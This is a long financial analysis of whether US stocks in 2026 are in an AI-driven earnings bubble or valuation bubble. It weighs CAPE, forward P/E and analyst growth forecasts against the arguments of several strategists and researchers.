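Owners in the model ignore their rivals only partly, and their errors don't have to be large. *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment* estimates that modest mistakes in expectations can produce dramatic excess swings in prices. In a 2013 working-paper version, Greenwood and Hanson reported that they needed both errors to account for their findings. The shipping study therefore suggests that excitement about AI may not be enough to explain an earnings bubble, and that how much capacity competitors are adding also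 matters.

Memory chipmakers are planning to add a lot of capacity. In mid-2026 the South Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK Hynix announced plans to invest more than $520 billion in a chipmaking hub, NeoFeed reported. Over the next two days the Nasdaq rose nearly 4%. Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the US housing crisis, called the reaction "the beginning of the end". He had an interest in saying so because he was betting against chip shares, and the index may have risen for other reasons. But if investors bought shares because they saw the plan as a sign of strong demand and overlooked the extra supply, they made the shipowners' second error.

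The comparison works less well for Nvidia. Customers can't replace its processors with a rival's as easily as they can swap one bulk carrier for another, so new capacity elsewhere is less of a threat to its margins. Joshi thinks investors have overrated such advantages across the chip industry. In another post he pointed to DDR3, a nearly obsolete type of memory chip whose price had risen 600% in less than a year. That rise looks much more like the result of scarcity than of a lasting advantage, but it is weak evidence about Nvidia.

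Competition could also leave the companies that buy the chips with smaller profits than they expect. As 赵 reports, Berezin compared AI to electricity, which makes a business more efficient but not necessarily more profitable if all its competitors have it too.

### Forecasts of 20% a year

Stock analysts may be making the shipowners' first error. In early May 2026 they expected the earnings of S&P 500 companies to grow by 20.2% a year over roughly the next three to five years, compared with 18.6% at the peak of the dotcom bubble. Lamont, a portfolio manager at Acadian Asset Management who specializes in behavioral finance, reported these figures in *A pessimistic take on optimistic growth forecasts*, published on June 3. He took them from Yardeni Research, whose founder cited earnings as a reason to expect higher share prices, but Lamont thought the figures were a reason to worry.

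Since 1985, he noted, analysts have predicted long-term earnings growth of 13% a year on average, but companies have achieved about 7%. If current forecasts are also six percentage points too high, earnings will grow by about 14% a year. That would be about double the average since 1985, but after five years earnings would still be 23% lower than forecast.

The forecasts have weaknesses. Lamont acknowledges that relatively few analysts still publish long-term forecasts. The average also weights companies by market value, which favors highly priced companies that analysts expect to grow quickly. This alone could explain part of the historical gap. Lamont also offers a counterexample to his own argument. In 2016 he thought Tesla was absurdly overvalued, but over the next five years its business grew enough to seem to vindicate the buyers.

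Lamont relies on *Belief Overreaction and Stock Market Puzzles* (2024) for evidence that optimistic forecasts lead to poor returns. In that paper, Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues combined analysts' long-term growth forecasts for S&P 500 companies into a monthly index and compared it with the returns investors later earned, using forecasts from December 1981 to December 2015. High expected growth preceded low returns. The next table shows how much of the variation in five-year returns different measures explained.

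| Measure | Variation in five-year returns explained |
|---|---|
| One-year earnings forecasts | 3% |
| P/E | 7% |
| Long-term growth forecasts | 25% |
| P/E and long-term growth forecasts | 28% |
| Price relative to dividends | 48% |
| Price relative to dividends and long-term growth forecasts | 52% |

The P/E result helps the earnings-bubble case because in those years a low P/E gave little protection against poor returns, and long-term forecasts were a much better warning. But the price-to-dividend ratio, also a valuation measure, did better still, and adding the forecasts to it improved the result only slightly. The sample is also small, since thirty-four years contain only about seven separate five-year periods, and the dotcom bubble dominates one or two of them.

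Bordalo and colleagues argue that good news makes people too optimistic about the distant future. When analysts raised their long-term forecasts, earnings growth later tended to fall short of them, and these shortfalls went together with low returns. The reverse happened after the 2008 financial crisis, when expectations fell sharply and high returns followed. An earlier paper, *Diagnostic Expectations and Stock Returns* (Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues, 2019), found a similar pattern among individual companies. Shares with the most optimistic long-term forecasts had returned less than shares with the most pessimistic ones.

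In early July 2026, analysts expected S&P 500 earnings to rise by 25% over the coming year, according to The Irish Times' *Surging Wall Street profit forecasts fuel fears of ‘earnings bubble’* (2026). NeoFeed reported that their estimates had risen by almost 20% in six months, the biggest jump since 2021. Ben Inker of GMO, Grantham's firm, said that profit forecasts had never risen so fast except in a recovery from a crisis. Capital Economics warned in the same week that earnings expectations for AI companies might soon become hard to sustain.

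The 25% forecast is nevertheless weaker evidence of a bubble than the 20.2% one. In the study by Bordalo and colleagues, one-year forecasts barely predicted returns, and the researchers think these forecasts mostly reflect real movements in earnings. If that still holds, analysts could be badly wrong about 2030 even if they are roughly right about 2027. Higgins's forward P/Es would not reveal the mistake, because they normally cover only the next year.

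### Why analysts cut their forecasts late

Earnings bubbles are also hard to detect, according to Berezin, because analysts "typically only cut profit estimates after stocks have already fallen" (quoted by Lichtenberg). Analysts are likely to lag because they rely heavily on company results and managers' guidance, most of which comes once a quarter, whereas an investor can sell on a suspicion at any moment. An analyst who is alone in turning pessimistic also looks foolish until the boom ends.

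Some analysts may be raising their earnings forecasts because share prices have risen. Lamont points to South Korea, where share prices had tripled in a year while forward P/Es had fallen, because expected earnings had risen even faster. Lamont leaves open whether analysts saw business improving and investors responded to their forecasts, or prices rose first and analysts raised their forecasts to justify them.

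Evidence from Higgins's own firm doesn't settle the question either. Thirukkonda and Roemer (2026), in *Quick Take*, found that changes in expected earnings explained more of the differences in returns between industries in mid-2026 than at almost any time in nearly two decades. Investors were plainly distinguishing between companies by their expected profits, which is hard to reconcile with an indiscriminate mania. But the same close relationship would appear if analysts were changing their forecasts to follow share prices.

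Lichtenberg considers IBM proof of Berezin's point. IBM's shares fell 25% on July 14 after its revenue was 3.7% below expectations, and analysts at Bank of America and UBS lowered their estimates only afterward. This is weak evidence, because analysts could hardly have reacted to the bad news before it arrived. A better example is 2022, when the S&P 500 entered a bear market before profit estimates had fallen much. Strategists at the research firm Bernstein thought at the time that cuts to those estimates would have to follow, according to The Wealth Advisor.

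When earnings forecasts lag behind share prices, the forward P/E gives the wrong signal at the start of a bust. A share priced at $120 with expected earnings of $6 has a forward P/E of 20. If investors lose confidence and the price drops to $90 before analysts change their forecast, the ratio falls to 15 and the share looks like a bargain. When analysts then cut their forecast to $4, the ratio rises to 22.5. A lower forward P/E can therefore be an early sign of falling earnings.

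Rising share prices can also increase reported earnings directly. US accounting rules require companies to count gains on certain shareholdings as profit, even if they haven't sold the shares. Amazon owns part of the AI company Anthropic, and an increase in Anthropic's valuation added $16.8 billion to Amazon's pre-tax profits in the first quarter of 2026. In Acadian's *Waiter, there's a P in my E*, Lamont cited Baolian Wang's calculation that such gains at Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia had added $69 billion to S&P 500 earnings. Without those gains, earnings would have grown by about 16% over the year instead of 28%.

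This could become a loop, in which higher prices raise earnings and higher earnings seem to justify the prices. The effect matters most for trailing P/Es based on reported earnings. Analysts usually try to exclude one-off gains from their own figures, so those gains probably did little to lower the forward P/Es that Higgins used.

### What would count against the thesis

An earnings bubble looks much like real growth until it ends. In April 2024, the British investment platform AJ Bell (2024) asked whether the Magnificent Seven's earnings were in a bubble. Investors who sold because they suspected one would have missed two more years of rising profits and share prices. By September 2026, *The bigger risk may be an earnings bubble* (O'Mahony, 2026) had brought the idea to general readers, and earnings were still growing faster than prices.

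Skeptics can therefore explain the same facts more simply. Firstlinks, an Australian investment newsletter, argues that the price is defensible when earnings growth is in the top 1% of its historical range and valuations are only around the 80th percentile. Yet in its own example, share prices would drop by about 20% if expected earnings fell by even 10% and investors also cut the P/E by 10%.

BCA's optimists, Juan Correa and Noah Weisberger, replied to Berezin that computing power was still scarce and that the market underestimated the returns on AI spending. But 赵 reports that even they expected the spending boom to end, probably disruptively. They worried more about lower P/Es than about a collapse in earnings. After the debate, BCA's Vezina-Poirier judged in *The BCA Bull-Bear Clash* that both sides might be right over different periods, but that anyone pessimistic about the next six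 months still faced a high burden of proof.

Another quarter of record profits, higher forecasts or a lower forward P/E would not refute Berezin, because an earnings bubble can produce these too. The thesis is useful only if some evidence could count against it, and Joshi has said he would change his mind if profit margins returned to normal without hurting profits. In the earlier example, a fall in the price of a chip from $10 to $7 cut the profit on each one from $6 to $3, so the company would have to sell twice as many chips to earn as much as before. If chipmakers achieved something similar once the new factories were running, it would be strong evidence that demand had been real and that the earnings boom was not just a product of scarcity.

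A slowdown in AI capital spending would test Berezin's version. He expects it to hurt chip suppliers and data center operators, so if their profits held up for a year or more after their customers cut back, he would have been wrong about what supported those profits. Lamont's forecasts will take longer to check. Growth of 20.2% a year would raise earnings by 44% in two years, and a boom could easily do that before a bust, so the test is whether the growth continues in later years.

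Joshi told Lichtenberg that AI capital spending would most likely peak in late 2026 or the first half of 2027, which fits Higgins's forecast of a crash in 2027. If spending kept climbing well after that, Joshi's timing would be wrong, but his argument about margins could remain plausible until supply caught up.

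## The case that valuations are still in a bubble

On June 16, 2026, less than three months after arguing that a bubble in technology's relative valuation had burst, Higgins warned clients about the valuation of the whole S&P 500. Its CAPE had climbed more than 12 points since early 2023 to above 40, a level it had last reached before the dotcom crash. He called this "one sign" that the AI rally might be in its blow-off phase, the last rush of gains before a crash (Investing.com, *Stretched S&P 500 valuations may point to late-stage AI boom, strategist says*, 2026).

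Higgins also gave two forward P/Es, which looked less alarming. The table compares all three measures with their dotcom peaks. The CAPE peak comes from Advisor Perspectives (2026).

| Measure | June 2026 | Dotcom peak | June level relative to peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAPE | above 40 | 44 | over 90% |
| Forward P/E, next 12 months | about 21 | above 24 | under 88% |
| Forward P/E, three years ahead | about 17 | above 22 | under 78% |

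The 12-month ratio is only slightly more reassuring than CAPE. The three-year ratio is lower because analysts expected profits to keep growing, so it depends even more on their forecasts.

The measures differ much more on what caused the rally. An analyst can split any gain in price between a higher ratio and higher earnings, but the split depends on the choice of ratio. Higgins found that a higher ratio accounted for just over two-thirds of the rally since early 2023 when he used CAPE, but only about 13% when he used three-year forecasts.

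A rise in CAPE from 28 to 40 multiplies prices by about 1.43 if ten-year average earnings don't change. If those earnings also grew by just under 20%, share prices rose by about 70% after inflation, and the higher CAPE accounts for about two-thirds of the compound gain. Someone who trusts the three-year forecasts would attribute nearly all of the same rally to higher expected profits.

Higgins was inclined to trust CAPE more, for three reasons. He doubted that companies could sustain their exceptional growth in earnings per share. Technology investment was high relative to GDP. And the market value of US companies outside finance was near a record relative to their net worth, or assets minus debts.

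The arguments about investment and net worth also give reasons to doubt that profits will last. The hyperscalers' capital spending was about 1.3% of US GDP and heading for 1.6% in 2026, according to Chancellor's part of Grantham's paper. Chipmakers book much of that unusually high spending as revenue, so their profits may be unusually high too. And when investors value companies at several times the cost of their assets, rivals have a strong incentive to build similar assets and compete for the profits. Net worth is an imperfect yardstick, though, because accounts record buildings and machines better than software, research or brands. Higgins still suspected an earnings bubble, as he had in March, but now used it to argue that valuations were too high.

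He also compared shares with government bonds, using the excess CAPE yield, which is 1 divided by CAPE, minus the inflation-adjusted yield on bonds. A CAPE of 40 gives an earnings yield of 2.5%, so if inflation-protected bonds pay 2%, shares offer half a percentage point more. At a CAPE of 20, they would offer three points more. Higgins considers this measure a reliable guide to how shares perform against Treasuries in the long run, and in June it pointed to below-average excess returns over the next decade. In August, Advisor Perspectives put a similar gap at about 1.1 points, less than half its average since 2010.

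### When an earnings bubble is also a valuation bubble

If current profits can't last, a P/E based on them makes a share look cheaper than it is. A little algebra separates what investors pay for expected profits from how inflated those profits are:

price ÷ sustainable earnings = forward P/E × (expected earnings ÷ sustainable earnings)

A valuation bubble raises the forward P/E, while an earnings bubble raises expected earnings relative to sustainable earnings. Suppose two companies can each sustain earnings of $7 per share, but analysts expect one to earn $10.

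| | Valuation bubble | Earnings bubble |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $210 | $210 |
| Expected earnings | $7 | $10 |
| Sustainable earnings | $7 | $7 |
| Ten-year average earnings | $5 | $5 |
| Forward P/E | 30 | 21 |
| CAPE | 42 | 42 |
| Price ÷ sustainable earnings | 30 | 30 |

If investors eventually pay 20 times sustainable earnings, both shares will fall to $140 and their buyers will lose a third of their money. CAPE is equally high for both, while the forward P/E is high for only one. But CAPE would also be 42 if the second company could keep earning $10, and $210 would then be an ordinary price. CAPE can therefore reveal an earnings bubble that the forward P/E misses, but it will also sometimes signal a bubble when there isn't one.

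In June the S&P 500 traded at 21 times expected earnings. If only one-eighth of those expected profits were temporary, the index would have been at 24 times sustainable earnings, close to its dotcom peak. Like Berezin's calculation with 2019 margins, though, this calculation adjusts only the profits of 2026.

Higgins's March test has the same weakness. By the estimates given earlier, technology shares then traded at about 20 times expected earnings and the rest of the index at 19, a premium of 5%. If technology's expected earnings were 30% higher than the sector could sustain, investors were paying 26 times sustainable earnings, a premium of 37%.

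In Haver Analytics' *Never Have Investors Paid So Much for So Little Corporate Output* (2026), the economist David Levy avoids the argument over earnings by comparing the market value of US corporations with their value added, a measure of what they produce. From 1947 to 1995 this ratio averaged 115% and never exceeded 172%. It reached 302% at the dotcom peak and 454% at the end of 2025, and Levy estimated it at 485–490% for the second quarter of 2026. He argues that P/Es alone understate investors' expectations because investors are paying high multiples of profits that already reflect historically wide margins.

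The increase is striking, but Levy acknowledges problems with the data. Share prices reflect profits that US companies earn abroad, while the value-added figure covers only domestic output. The Federal Reserve stopped publishing its series for the value of domestic corporations in 2014 because of similar concerns, so Haver calculates the recent figures itself. The ratio is also a poor warning of a crash, since it had already passed its dotcom peak before the pandemic, at 327%, and has since risen by about half. Levy also accepts that an AI-driven golden age could justify the prices.

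### How far Capital Economics moved

Capital Economics shifted its emphasis from earnings to valuations over the spring and summer of 2026. In May, the firm was still telling clients in its *Capital Daily* to forget the S&P 500's valuation because the index's earnings were "flashing red". Nine days after Higgins's June note, it described the "equity bubble" as "close to bursting", according to Ma's *AI boom may be on its last legs amid stock volatility* (2026). On September 14 Higgins, by then the firm's chief economic adviser for financial markets, saw "plenty of signs" that the AI bubble had reached its late stages, according to CBS News' *The AI bubble is leaking air, some economists say. Should investors worry?*

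A week later, Capital Economics rejected the inference that many readers had drawn from the March note. In *The AI bubble hasn't burst yet*, dated September 21, it said it did not think the fall in technology's relative valuations meant that the bubble had burst, and that the rally might have "a bit further to go".

This was a large change from March, when Higgins used the lower premium to argue that, on one test, the bubble had burst. In September, his firm considered the lower premium and concluded that the bubble was still there. The two positions don't strictly contradict each other, because the March claim was conditional, but by September the firm had rejected the test it depended on. Higgins had also suggested in March that investors might not be overpaying for chipmakers' earnings, but by September his colleagues counted the whole market's valuation among the signs of a bubble.

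Part of the change came from the market. The S&P 500's forward P/E rose from 19.3 in late March to about 21 in June, so investors were paying almost 9% more for each dollar of expected profit. But CAPE was already about 40 in January, by Chancellor's figures, so Higgins could have made much of his June argument in March.

Capital Economics changed the timing of its forecast less than its reasoning. In its outlook for 2026, the firm expected the AI rally to last through the year and valuations eventually to become stretched enough for a correction, probably not before 2027. Its September view was close to this, and the March note looks more like a temporary departure. In November, with share prices already falling, the firm expected further losses as growth in AI investment slowed (Ma, 2026, *Stocks will tumble much further as AI investment will slow next year*).

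### Reilly's signs of a late-stage bubble

James Reilly, a senior markets economist at Capital Economics, wrote in a September 10 note that most of the indicators he followed were "at, or close to, levels that have preceded past stock market peaks" (quoted in Ma, 2026, *Stocks are in a late-stage bubble and poised to crash 21%*).

- CAPE was close to its dotcom peak, and shares were nearly as expensive relative to Treasury bonds as they had been then.
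- Analysts expected earnings per share to grow over the next 12 months about as fast as they had at the peak of the dotcom bubble.
- Analysts expected the combined free cash flow of the top AI hyperscalers to turn negative in 2027.
- A few companies made up an extreme share of the market's value.
- Companies were selling large amounts of new stock.

These signs aren't independent, because high share prices raise CAPE, make shares expensive relative to bonds and encourage companies to issue stock. The one-year earnings forecast is probably the weakest sign, since Bordalo and colleagues found that such forecasts barely predicted returns.

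The comparison with bonds is more troubling. Siegel argued that investors could reasonably pay higher P/Es when bonds paid very little, but the 10-year Treasury yield reached 4.97% the day after Reilly's note. Siegel used yields adjusted for inflation, which this figure is not, but it would still be hard to defend 2026 share prices by pointing to low interest rates.

Stock issuance is the only item on the list that Reilly linked to the timing of a bubble's end, because similar booms have come within months of one. Managers have good reason to sell shares when they think the price is high, and investors have to find money to buy them. In January, Chancellor observed that AI companies were raising most of their capital privately. Ma reported that by the end of June the rocket company SpaceX had raised $85.7 billion in an initial public offering, and Alphabet had raised nearly $85 billion by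 selling new shares. But the biggest bull markets usually attract new issues well before they end, and Capital Economics still expected the S&P 500 to rise by the end of the year.

### High multiples of high profits

GMO made the valuation case in January, two months before Higgins's note. Grantham relies on a study of more than 300 bubbles, identified by GMO's two-standard-deviation rule. Some bubbles in commodities and developing markets turned out to be lasting changes, but in large developed stock markets prices had always returned to trend, as they did in the US after 1929, 1972 and 2000.

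The latest bubble in US shares is an exception. They met GMO's definition of a bubble in December 2021, and in 2022 the S&P 500 fell 25% and the Magnificent Seven almost 50%, but the market recovered before prices reached the old trend. Grantham attributes the recovery to the launch of ChatGPT and treats it as an interruption in the fall. He may be right, but the trend could also have changed, as it did for some of the commodities in his study. He names only three earlier bubbles in US shares, which is too few to rule this out.

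Grantham's view that earnings and the P/E rise and fall together doesn't depend on that record. It implies that in good times investors pay a higher multiple for earnings that are already unusually high. Suppose earnings are 25% above trend and the P/E is 25% above normal. The share price is then 1.25 × 1.25, or about 1.56, times what it would otherwise be. If only one of the two returns to normal, the price falls by 20%, but if both do, it falls by 36%. Grantham expects both to fall when the AI bubble deflates, so on his account, having part of the excess in earnings gives investors no reason to feel safer.

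GMO used similar assumptions during the dotcom bubble, with some success. In January 2000 it assumed that both valuations and profit margins would return to their averages, and forecast that US shares would lose 1.9% a year after inflation over the next decade. They lost 3.5% a year, or about 30% in total. We can't judge how often the method fails from one good forecast made at an exceptional moment. Even Grantham saw no sign in January 2026 that the market was near its top. He was waiting for the most speculative shares to collapse, high-quality companies to pull ahead and the broad market to slow down.

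Steve Hanke, an economist at Johns Hopkins University, also sees two bubbles, one in valuations and one in earnings (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Why IBM just suffered its worst stock crash of all time*). He sees the valuation bubble in CAPE, but considers the earnings bubble more dangerous.

Hanke blames private banks more than the Federal Reserve. When a bank makes a loan, it creates new money by crediting the borrower's account. The borrower can push up share prices by buying shares, or build a data center, which turns the money into revenue for chipmakers and builders. Lending could therefore inflate both share prices and the earnings that seem to justify them, and tighter credit could reduce both. Lichtenberg put much the same idea to Hanke, who answered that markets were "getting mugged by reality".

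Hanke's evidence in the interview was record bank profits, including $21.2 billion at JPMorgan, the most any US bank had ever earned in a quarter. This is weak evidence for his mechanism, because banks also make money from trading and arranging share sales, so high profits don't show how much they have lent or what the borrowers bought. Data on lending to AI companies and to people buying shares would be a better test.

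### What a high CAPE leaves out

Fast growth raises CAPE, as Siegel noted, and today's leading companies were much smaller ten years ago. Suppose they earned $1 in the first year of the ten-year window and $6 in the last, growing at a steady rate, while all other companies together earned $4 every year. Total earnings are now $10, but the ten-year average is only about $6.90. At a price of $200, investors are paying 20 times last year's earnings, and CAPE is 29. The leaders' growth alone has added nine points to CAPE, even if their profits are real.

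How much of the S&P 500's high CAPE could come from ordinary growth? With CAPE at 40 and the forward P/E at 21, expected earnings were about 1.9 times their ten-year average. Part of the gap is due to accounting, because analysts usually forecast operating earnings, which by Siegel's figures average 15.5% more than the reported earnings in CAPE. Steady growth explains another part. Lamont put actual earnings growth since 1985 at about 7% a year, or roughly 4% after inflation, and at 4% next year's earnings would be about 1.23 times the average of the past ten years. Together, the two adjustments turn a forward P/E of 21 into a CAPE of about 30:

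21 × 1.155 × 1.23 ≈ 30

The actual CAPE was a third higher, so expected earnings were about a third above the level that normal growth would have produced. Whether CAPE or the forward P/E is the better guide depends largely on whether that extra third will last. The market was at 21 times sustainable earnings if all of it lasts, and at about 28 times, higher than the forward P/E at the dotcom peak, if none of it does. The estimate is rough, partly because the ten-year window still included the 2020 pandemic recession, which lowered average earnings.

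The gap was similar at the dotcom peak, when CAPE was about 1.8 times the forward P/E. Investors could have dismissed CAPE then too by pointing to the leading companies' rapid growth, but reported earnings soon fell by more than half. That is only one precedent, though, and the leading companies of 2026 may keep more of their profits.

Even if fast growth fully justifies a high CAPE, investors can still lose a lot. Randall (2026) reports in *Is the AI stock boom heading for a dot-com reckoning?* that researchers at the European Central Bank warned that a correction could be severe whether AI valuations were rational or speculative. In the textbook formula for a share's value, lowering expected growth from 5% to 4% can cut that value by a quarter, even without a bubble.

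CAPE is also a poor guide to when such a loss will come. Chancellor's figures, which differ a little from Campbell and Shiller's, put its average since 1880 at 17.6 and its level shortly before the 1929 crash at 32.6. It passed that level in mid-1997 but kept rising until early 2000, when it reached 43.5. Anyone who sold shares when CAPE passed its 1929 high missed more than two years of the boom.

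The AI rally has been even harder on investors who relied on CAPE. At the start of 2023, after a bear market, CAPE was still about 28, or some 60% above its long-run average. An investor who stayed out for that reason had missed a gain of roughly 70% after inflation by June 2026. Share prices would have to fall by about 40% in real terms to return to their level at the start of 2023.

Higgins's use of the excess CAPE yield is closer to what Campbell and Shiller intended for CAPE, which they never offered as a tool for timing the market. His June forecast of below-average returns relative to Treasuries covers the next ten years, so neither a crash in 2027 nor another year of rising prices would settle whether it was right.

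## The case that profits justify the prices

While CAPE was approaching its dotcom peak in June 2026, some strategists denied that US shares were in a bubble. Chen Zhao, chief global strategist of the research firm Alpine Macro, told the RMB Think Summit, an investment conference, "Bubble has to be in price." He meant how much investors will pay per unit of profit, according to Currency News' *The AI bubble that isn’t quite a bubble yet* (2026). By this definition, enthusiasm, heavy capital spending and high valuations aren't enough on their own to make a bubble.

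In the late 1990s, Zhao said, investors paid higher and higher multiples while corporate profits were shrinking, and unprofitable companies often traded at higher multiples than profitable ones. (He presumably meant multiples of sales, since a company without profits has no meaningful P/E.) In 2026, by contrast, he saw that the Nasdaq 100's P/E had slipped while profits "went through the roof", and investors were dumping any company that missed its profit targets. Broadcom's shares had just fallen 15% because its guidance disappointed investors, although demand for its AI chips was strong.

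Zhao thinks American markets produce a bubble about once a decade and that AI will be this decade's, but he thought the market was still in a boom in June.

His definition leaves out Higgins's earnings bubble, because shares priced at 20 times profits would not count as a bubble even if those profits were about to halve. Oppenheimer, the Goldman Sachs strategist, had used a wider definition in October 2025, according to Axios' *Goldman Sachs says we're not in an AI bubble (yet)* (2025). He said a bubble forms when prices and valuations surge until the companies behind an innovation are valued at more than the cash they are likely to generate. Inflated profits can push a share's price above that limit as easily as an inflated P/E can. Oppenheimer still found no bubble, because profits were strong and valuations were much lower than in earlier bubbles.

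### How much of the gain came from earnings

The main evidence for this position comes from splitting share price gains into changes in expected earnings and changes in the P/E.

Ben Snider, Goldman's chief US equity strategist, made this case in June in a Financial Times article, *Earnings, not valuations, are fuelling the US stock market*. Since January the S&P 500 had risen by about 10% and analysts' earnings forecasts by 15%, so the forward P/E he reported had fallen from 22 to 21. In a portfolio of companies that supply the AI build-out, such as chipmakers and power equipment firms, the price had risen 33% and expected earnings 30%. Investors were paying about 2% more for each dollar of expected profit, but earnings accounted for nearly all of the gain.

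ClearBridge, an American fund manager, compared 2025 with the dotcom boom in *The Long View* (2025). Technology shares rose 23.3% in 2025, but expected earnings grew faster, so the P/E fell. If the P/E fell by 5%, for instance, expected earnings must have grown by about 30%. In the last surge before the March 2000 peak, most of the gain came from a rising P/E.

| Shares and period | Price | Part due to expected earnings | Part due to forward P/E |
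|---|---|---|---|
| US market, final dotcom surge | up sharply | the smaller part | the larger part |
| S&P 500, 2025 | up | over 80% of the gain | under 20% of the gain |
| Technology sector, 2025 | +23.3% | more than the whole gain | negative |
| S&P 500, January to June 2026 | +10% | +15% | −4% |
| AI suppliers, January to June 2026 | +33% | +30% | +2% |

These figures are good evidence that investors weren't just bidding up the P/E. They don't quite support Zhao's stronger claim that there had been no multiple expansion and that profit had driven the bull market "totally", because up to a fifth of the S&P 500's gain in 2025 came from a higher P/E. His definition also doesn't specify which profits to use. Using CAPE, which is based on ten years of profits, Higgins attributed two-thirds of the rally since early 2023 to a higher ratio.

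Zhao's picture of 1999 is also too simple. Many dotcom companies had no profits, but the technology sector as a whole had plenty. A June commentary from Advisor Perspectives (2026), which argues that there is no bubble, concedes that technology earnings jumped by more than 50% in 1999 before fading. One year of rapid growth, such as the 47% analysts expected in 2026, is therefore poor evidence that the growth will last. The difference was that in 1999 investors also paid a rising multiple for technology profits.

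People who hold this view cite cash flow as well as accounting profit. Late in 2025 J.P. Morgan Asset Management put the technology sector's free cash flow at nearly 20% of its sales, more than double the level of the late 1990s. ClearBridge added that AI investment was about 1% of US GDP, compared with 3% for the earlier technology and telecom boom. The investment comparison soon weakened, because by July 2026 US technology investment of all kinds had passed its 1990s peak as a share of GDP, according to Goldman Sachs' *Are US Stock Market Valuations Outpacing Fundamentals?* (2026).

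ClearBridge's valuation figure for the Magnificent Seven depends heavily on Tesla. It put the group at 53.3 times earnings, close to what investors paid for the leading shares of past manias, but at only 27.4 times without Tesla. If these are simple averages, Tesla traded at about 209 times earnings. Leaving it out is reasonable in a discussion of AI spending, since Tesla accounts for little of it. But Franklin Templeton, ClearBridge's parent company, was more concerned about the rest of the market. Its outlook for 2026 listed extreme valuations, circular financing and a surge in speculation by small investors as "unhealthy parallels" with earlier bubbles, though it concluded that the leading companies were much sounder than their predecessors.

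### Three readings of the fall in technology's P/E

In early April 2026, two weeks after Higgins's note, three prominent investors and strategists saw the same fall in technology valuations as a reason to buy. Lichtenberg (2026) collected their views in *The AI trade is over*.

Technology shares had just had one of their worst stretches relative to the global market since the early 1970s. Their forward P/E was below those of industrial companies, consumer staples (makers of everyday goods such as food) and consumer discretionary companies (sellers of things people can put off buying). Oppenheimer called this the "technology value opportunity". The discount was specific to technology, since in mid-March the sector was 9.3% below its five-year average valuation while the S&P 500 was 6% above its own, according to DataTrek figures that Phil published in the newsletter Opening Bell Daily.

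Goldman also used the PEG ratio, which divides the P/E by the expected growth rate of earnings. A share priced at 20 times earnings with expected growth of 40% has a PEG of 0.5. Technology's PEG had dropped below the global market's for the first time since 2003–05, the aftermath of the dotcom bust.

The comparison with 2003 is less reassuring than it seems, because investors then were buying technology after its profits had collapsed, whereas in April 2026 they were buying it at record profits. The PEG also relies on two forecasts, one of next year's earnings and one of growth. A share that costs $200, with expected earnings of $10 and expected growth of 40%, has a P/E of 20 and a PEG of 0.5. If the company can sustain only $8 of earnings and 15% growth, the P/E is really 25 and the PEG 1.7. The original forecasts therefore understated the P/E by a fifth and the PEG by more than two-thirds.

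Michael Wilson, Morgan Stanley's chief US equity strategist, focused more on the whole index. He thought the correction was well advanced and the S&P 500 was "carving out a low". Its forward P/E had fallen 18% from its peak of the previous six months. He said a larger fall is rare unless there is a recession or the Federal Reserve raises interest rates sharply, and he expected neither. The Magnificent Seven traded at about 24 times expected earnings and consumer staples at 22, though analysts expected the seven companies' earnings to grow more than three times as fast.

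Wilson acknowledged that free cash flow was falling and that investors doubted the returns on AI spending, but he believed share prices already reflected those worries. He thought the remaining danger was that Treasury yields might climb back above 4.50%, a level that had pushed P/Es down in the past. His timing was good at first, since the index was up about 10% for the year by June, but by September the 10-year yield was close to 5%.

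David Royal, chief investment officer of the financial services company Thrivent, came closest to Higgins's view. When Lichtenberg asked whether the bubble had already burst without anyone noticing, Royal said he thought he agreed, and that it "came down in a pretty orderly way". He cited Nvidia, whose share price had barely moved for about three quarters while its forward P/E dropped from the low 30s to around 20. With a flat price, a fall from 32 to 20 means expected earnings rose by 60%.

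Unlike Zhao, Royal accepted that there had been a bubble. He agreed with Higgins about the P/E, but Higgins worried that the excess might have moved into earnings, while Royal's investment team unanimously wanted to add shares. Thrivent still held shares in most of the big technology companies, and Royal said he would consider buying more Nvidia if the price fell further. He was also telling the firm's advisers to sell some shares for clients whose gains had left them holding more than they had planned.

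### Is a low P/E a warning?

Snider complained in a July interview that investors treat both high and low valuations as warning signs. According to 财联社's *高盛反驳AI泡沫3大担忧* (2026), a Chinese report of the interview, he defended chip shares by pointing out that multiples had hardly risen for most of the semiconductor industry, including memory chips. He took this to mean that investors were still skeptical. He found bearish opinions reassuring, because he thought shares would clearly be too expensive if everyone believed the future was bright.

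Snider has a point about the critics. Someone who calls a P/E of 35 a valuation bubble and a P/E of 20 an earnings bubble will see a bubble in chip shares whether their P/E is high or low. But Snider's reasoning has the same flaw in reverse, because he treats doubt about chip profits as a reason to buy and presumably wouldn't treat confidence as a reason to sell until everyone shared it. Memory makers had very low P/Es at past peaks, which shows that such doubts can be justified. Whether the share price allows for a large enough decline in profits matters more than how skeptical investors are.

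His argument is stronger for the hyperscalers. In early July, after one of their worst months ever, their P/Es were the lowest in ten years, similar to those of March 2020 and the end of the 2022 bear market. Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet have large businesses that predate the AI boom, so it is much harder to imagine their profits collapsing the way memory-chip makers' profits can.

### Profit growth at the median company

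Snider argued that earnings growth was broad. This matters because a slump in chips could undo most of the market's earnings growth if profits were rising only at a few chipmakers. Excluding the largest technology companies, the median S&P 500 company increased its earnings by 14% in the first quarter of 2026. That was the best quarter in more than a decade, apart from those that followed the 2018 tax cuts and the 2021 reopening. In every sector, analysts had raised more forecasts than they had cut since January.

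The broadening of profits beyond the largest companies was new. At the end of 2025, J.P. Morgan Asset Management noted that this long-awaited change had "thus far failed to materialize". Over the year, analysts had raised their 2026 profit forecasts for the Magnificent Seven by 3.4% and cut those for the other 493 companies in the S&P 500 by 1.2%. By June 2026, Yardeni QuickTakes reported that the profits of the 493 had been growing faster since mid-2025. It added that circular financing and investment gains, which might inflate the largest companies' earnings, were not a problem for the rest.

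The median is an odd measure to use here, however, because it counts every company equally. Suppose one company in an index earns $80 and four others earn $5 each. If the large company's profits grow by 40% and the others' by 12%, the median growth rate is 12%, which makes the growth sound broad even though the large company supplied 93% of the new profit. Similarly, analysts in April expected the technology sector to supply 87% of the S&P 500's first-quarter earnings growth, according to Lichtenberg.

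Growth also seems to have narrowed during the year. The table compares Goldman's first-quarter figures with its running estimates for the second quarter, as reported by 赵 in *高盛合伙人：盈利才是核心驱动力，标普500年内有望再创历史新高*. The index figures exclude large one-off gains.

| Earnings growth over a year earlier | First quarter of 2026 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 as a whole | 18% | 26% |
| Median company | 14% | 12% |

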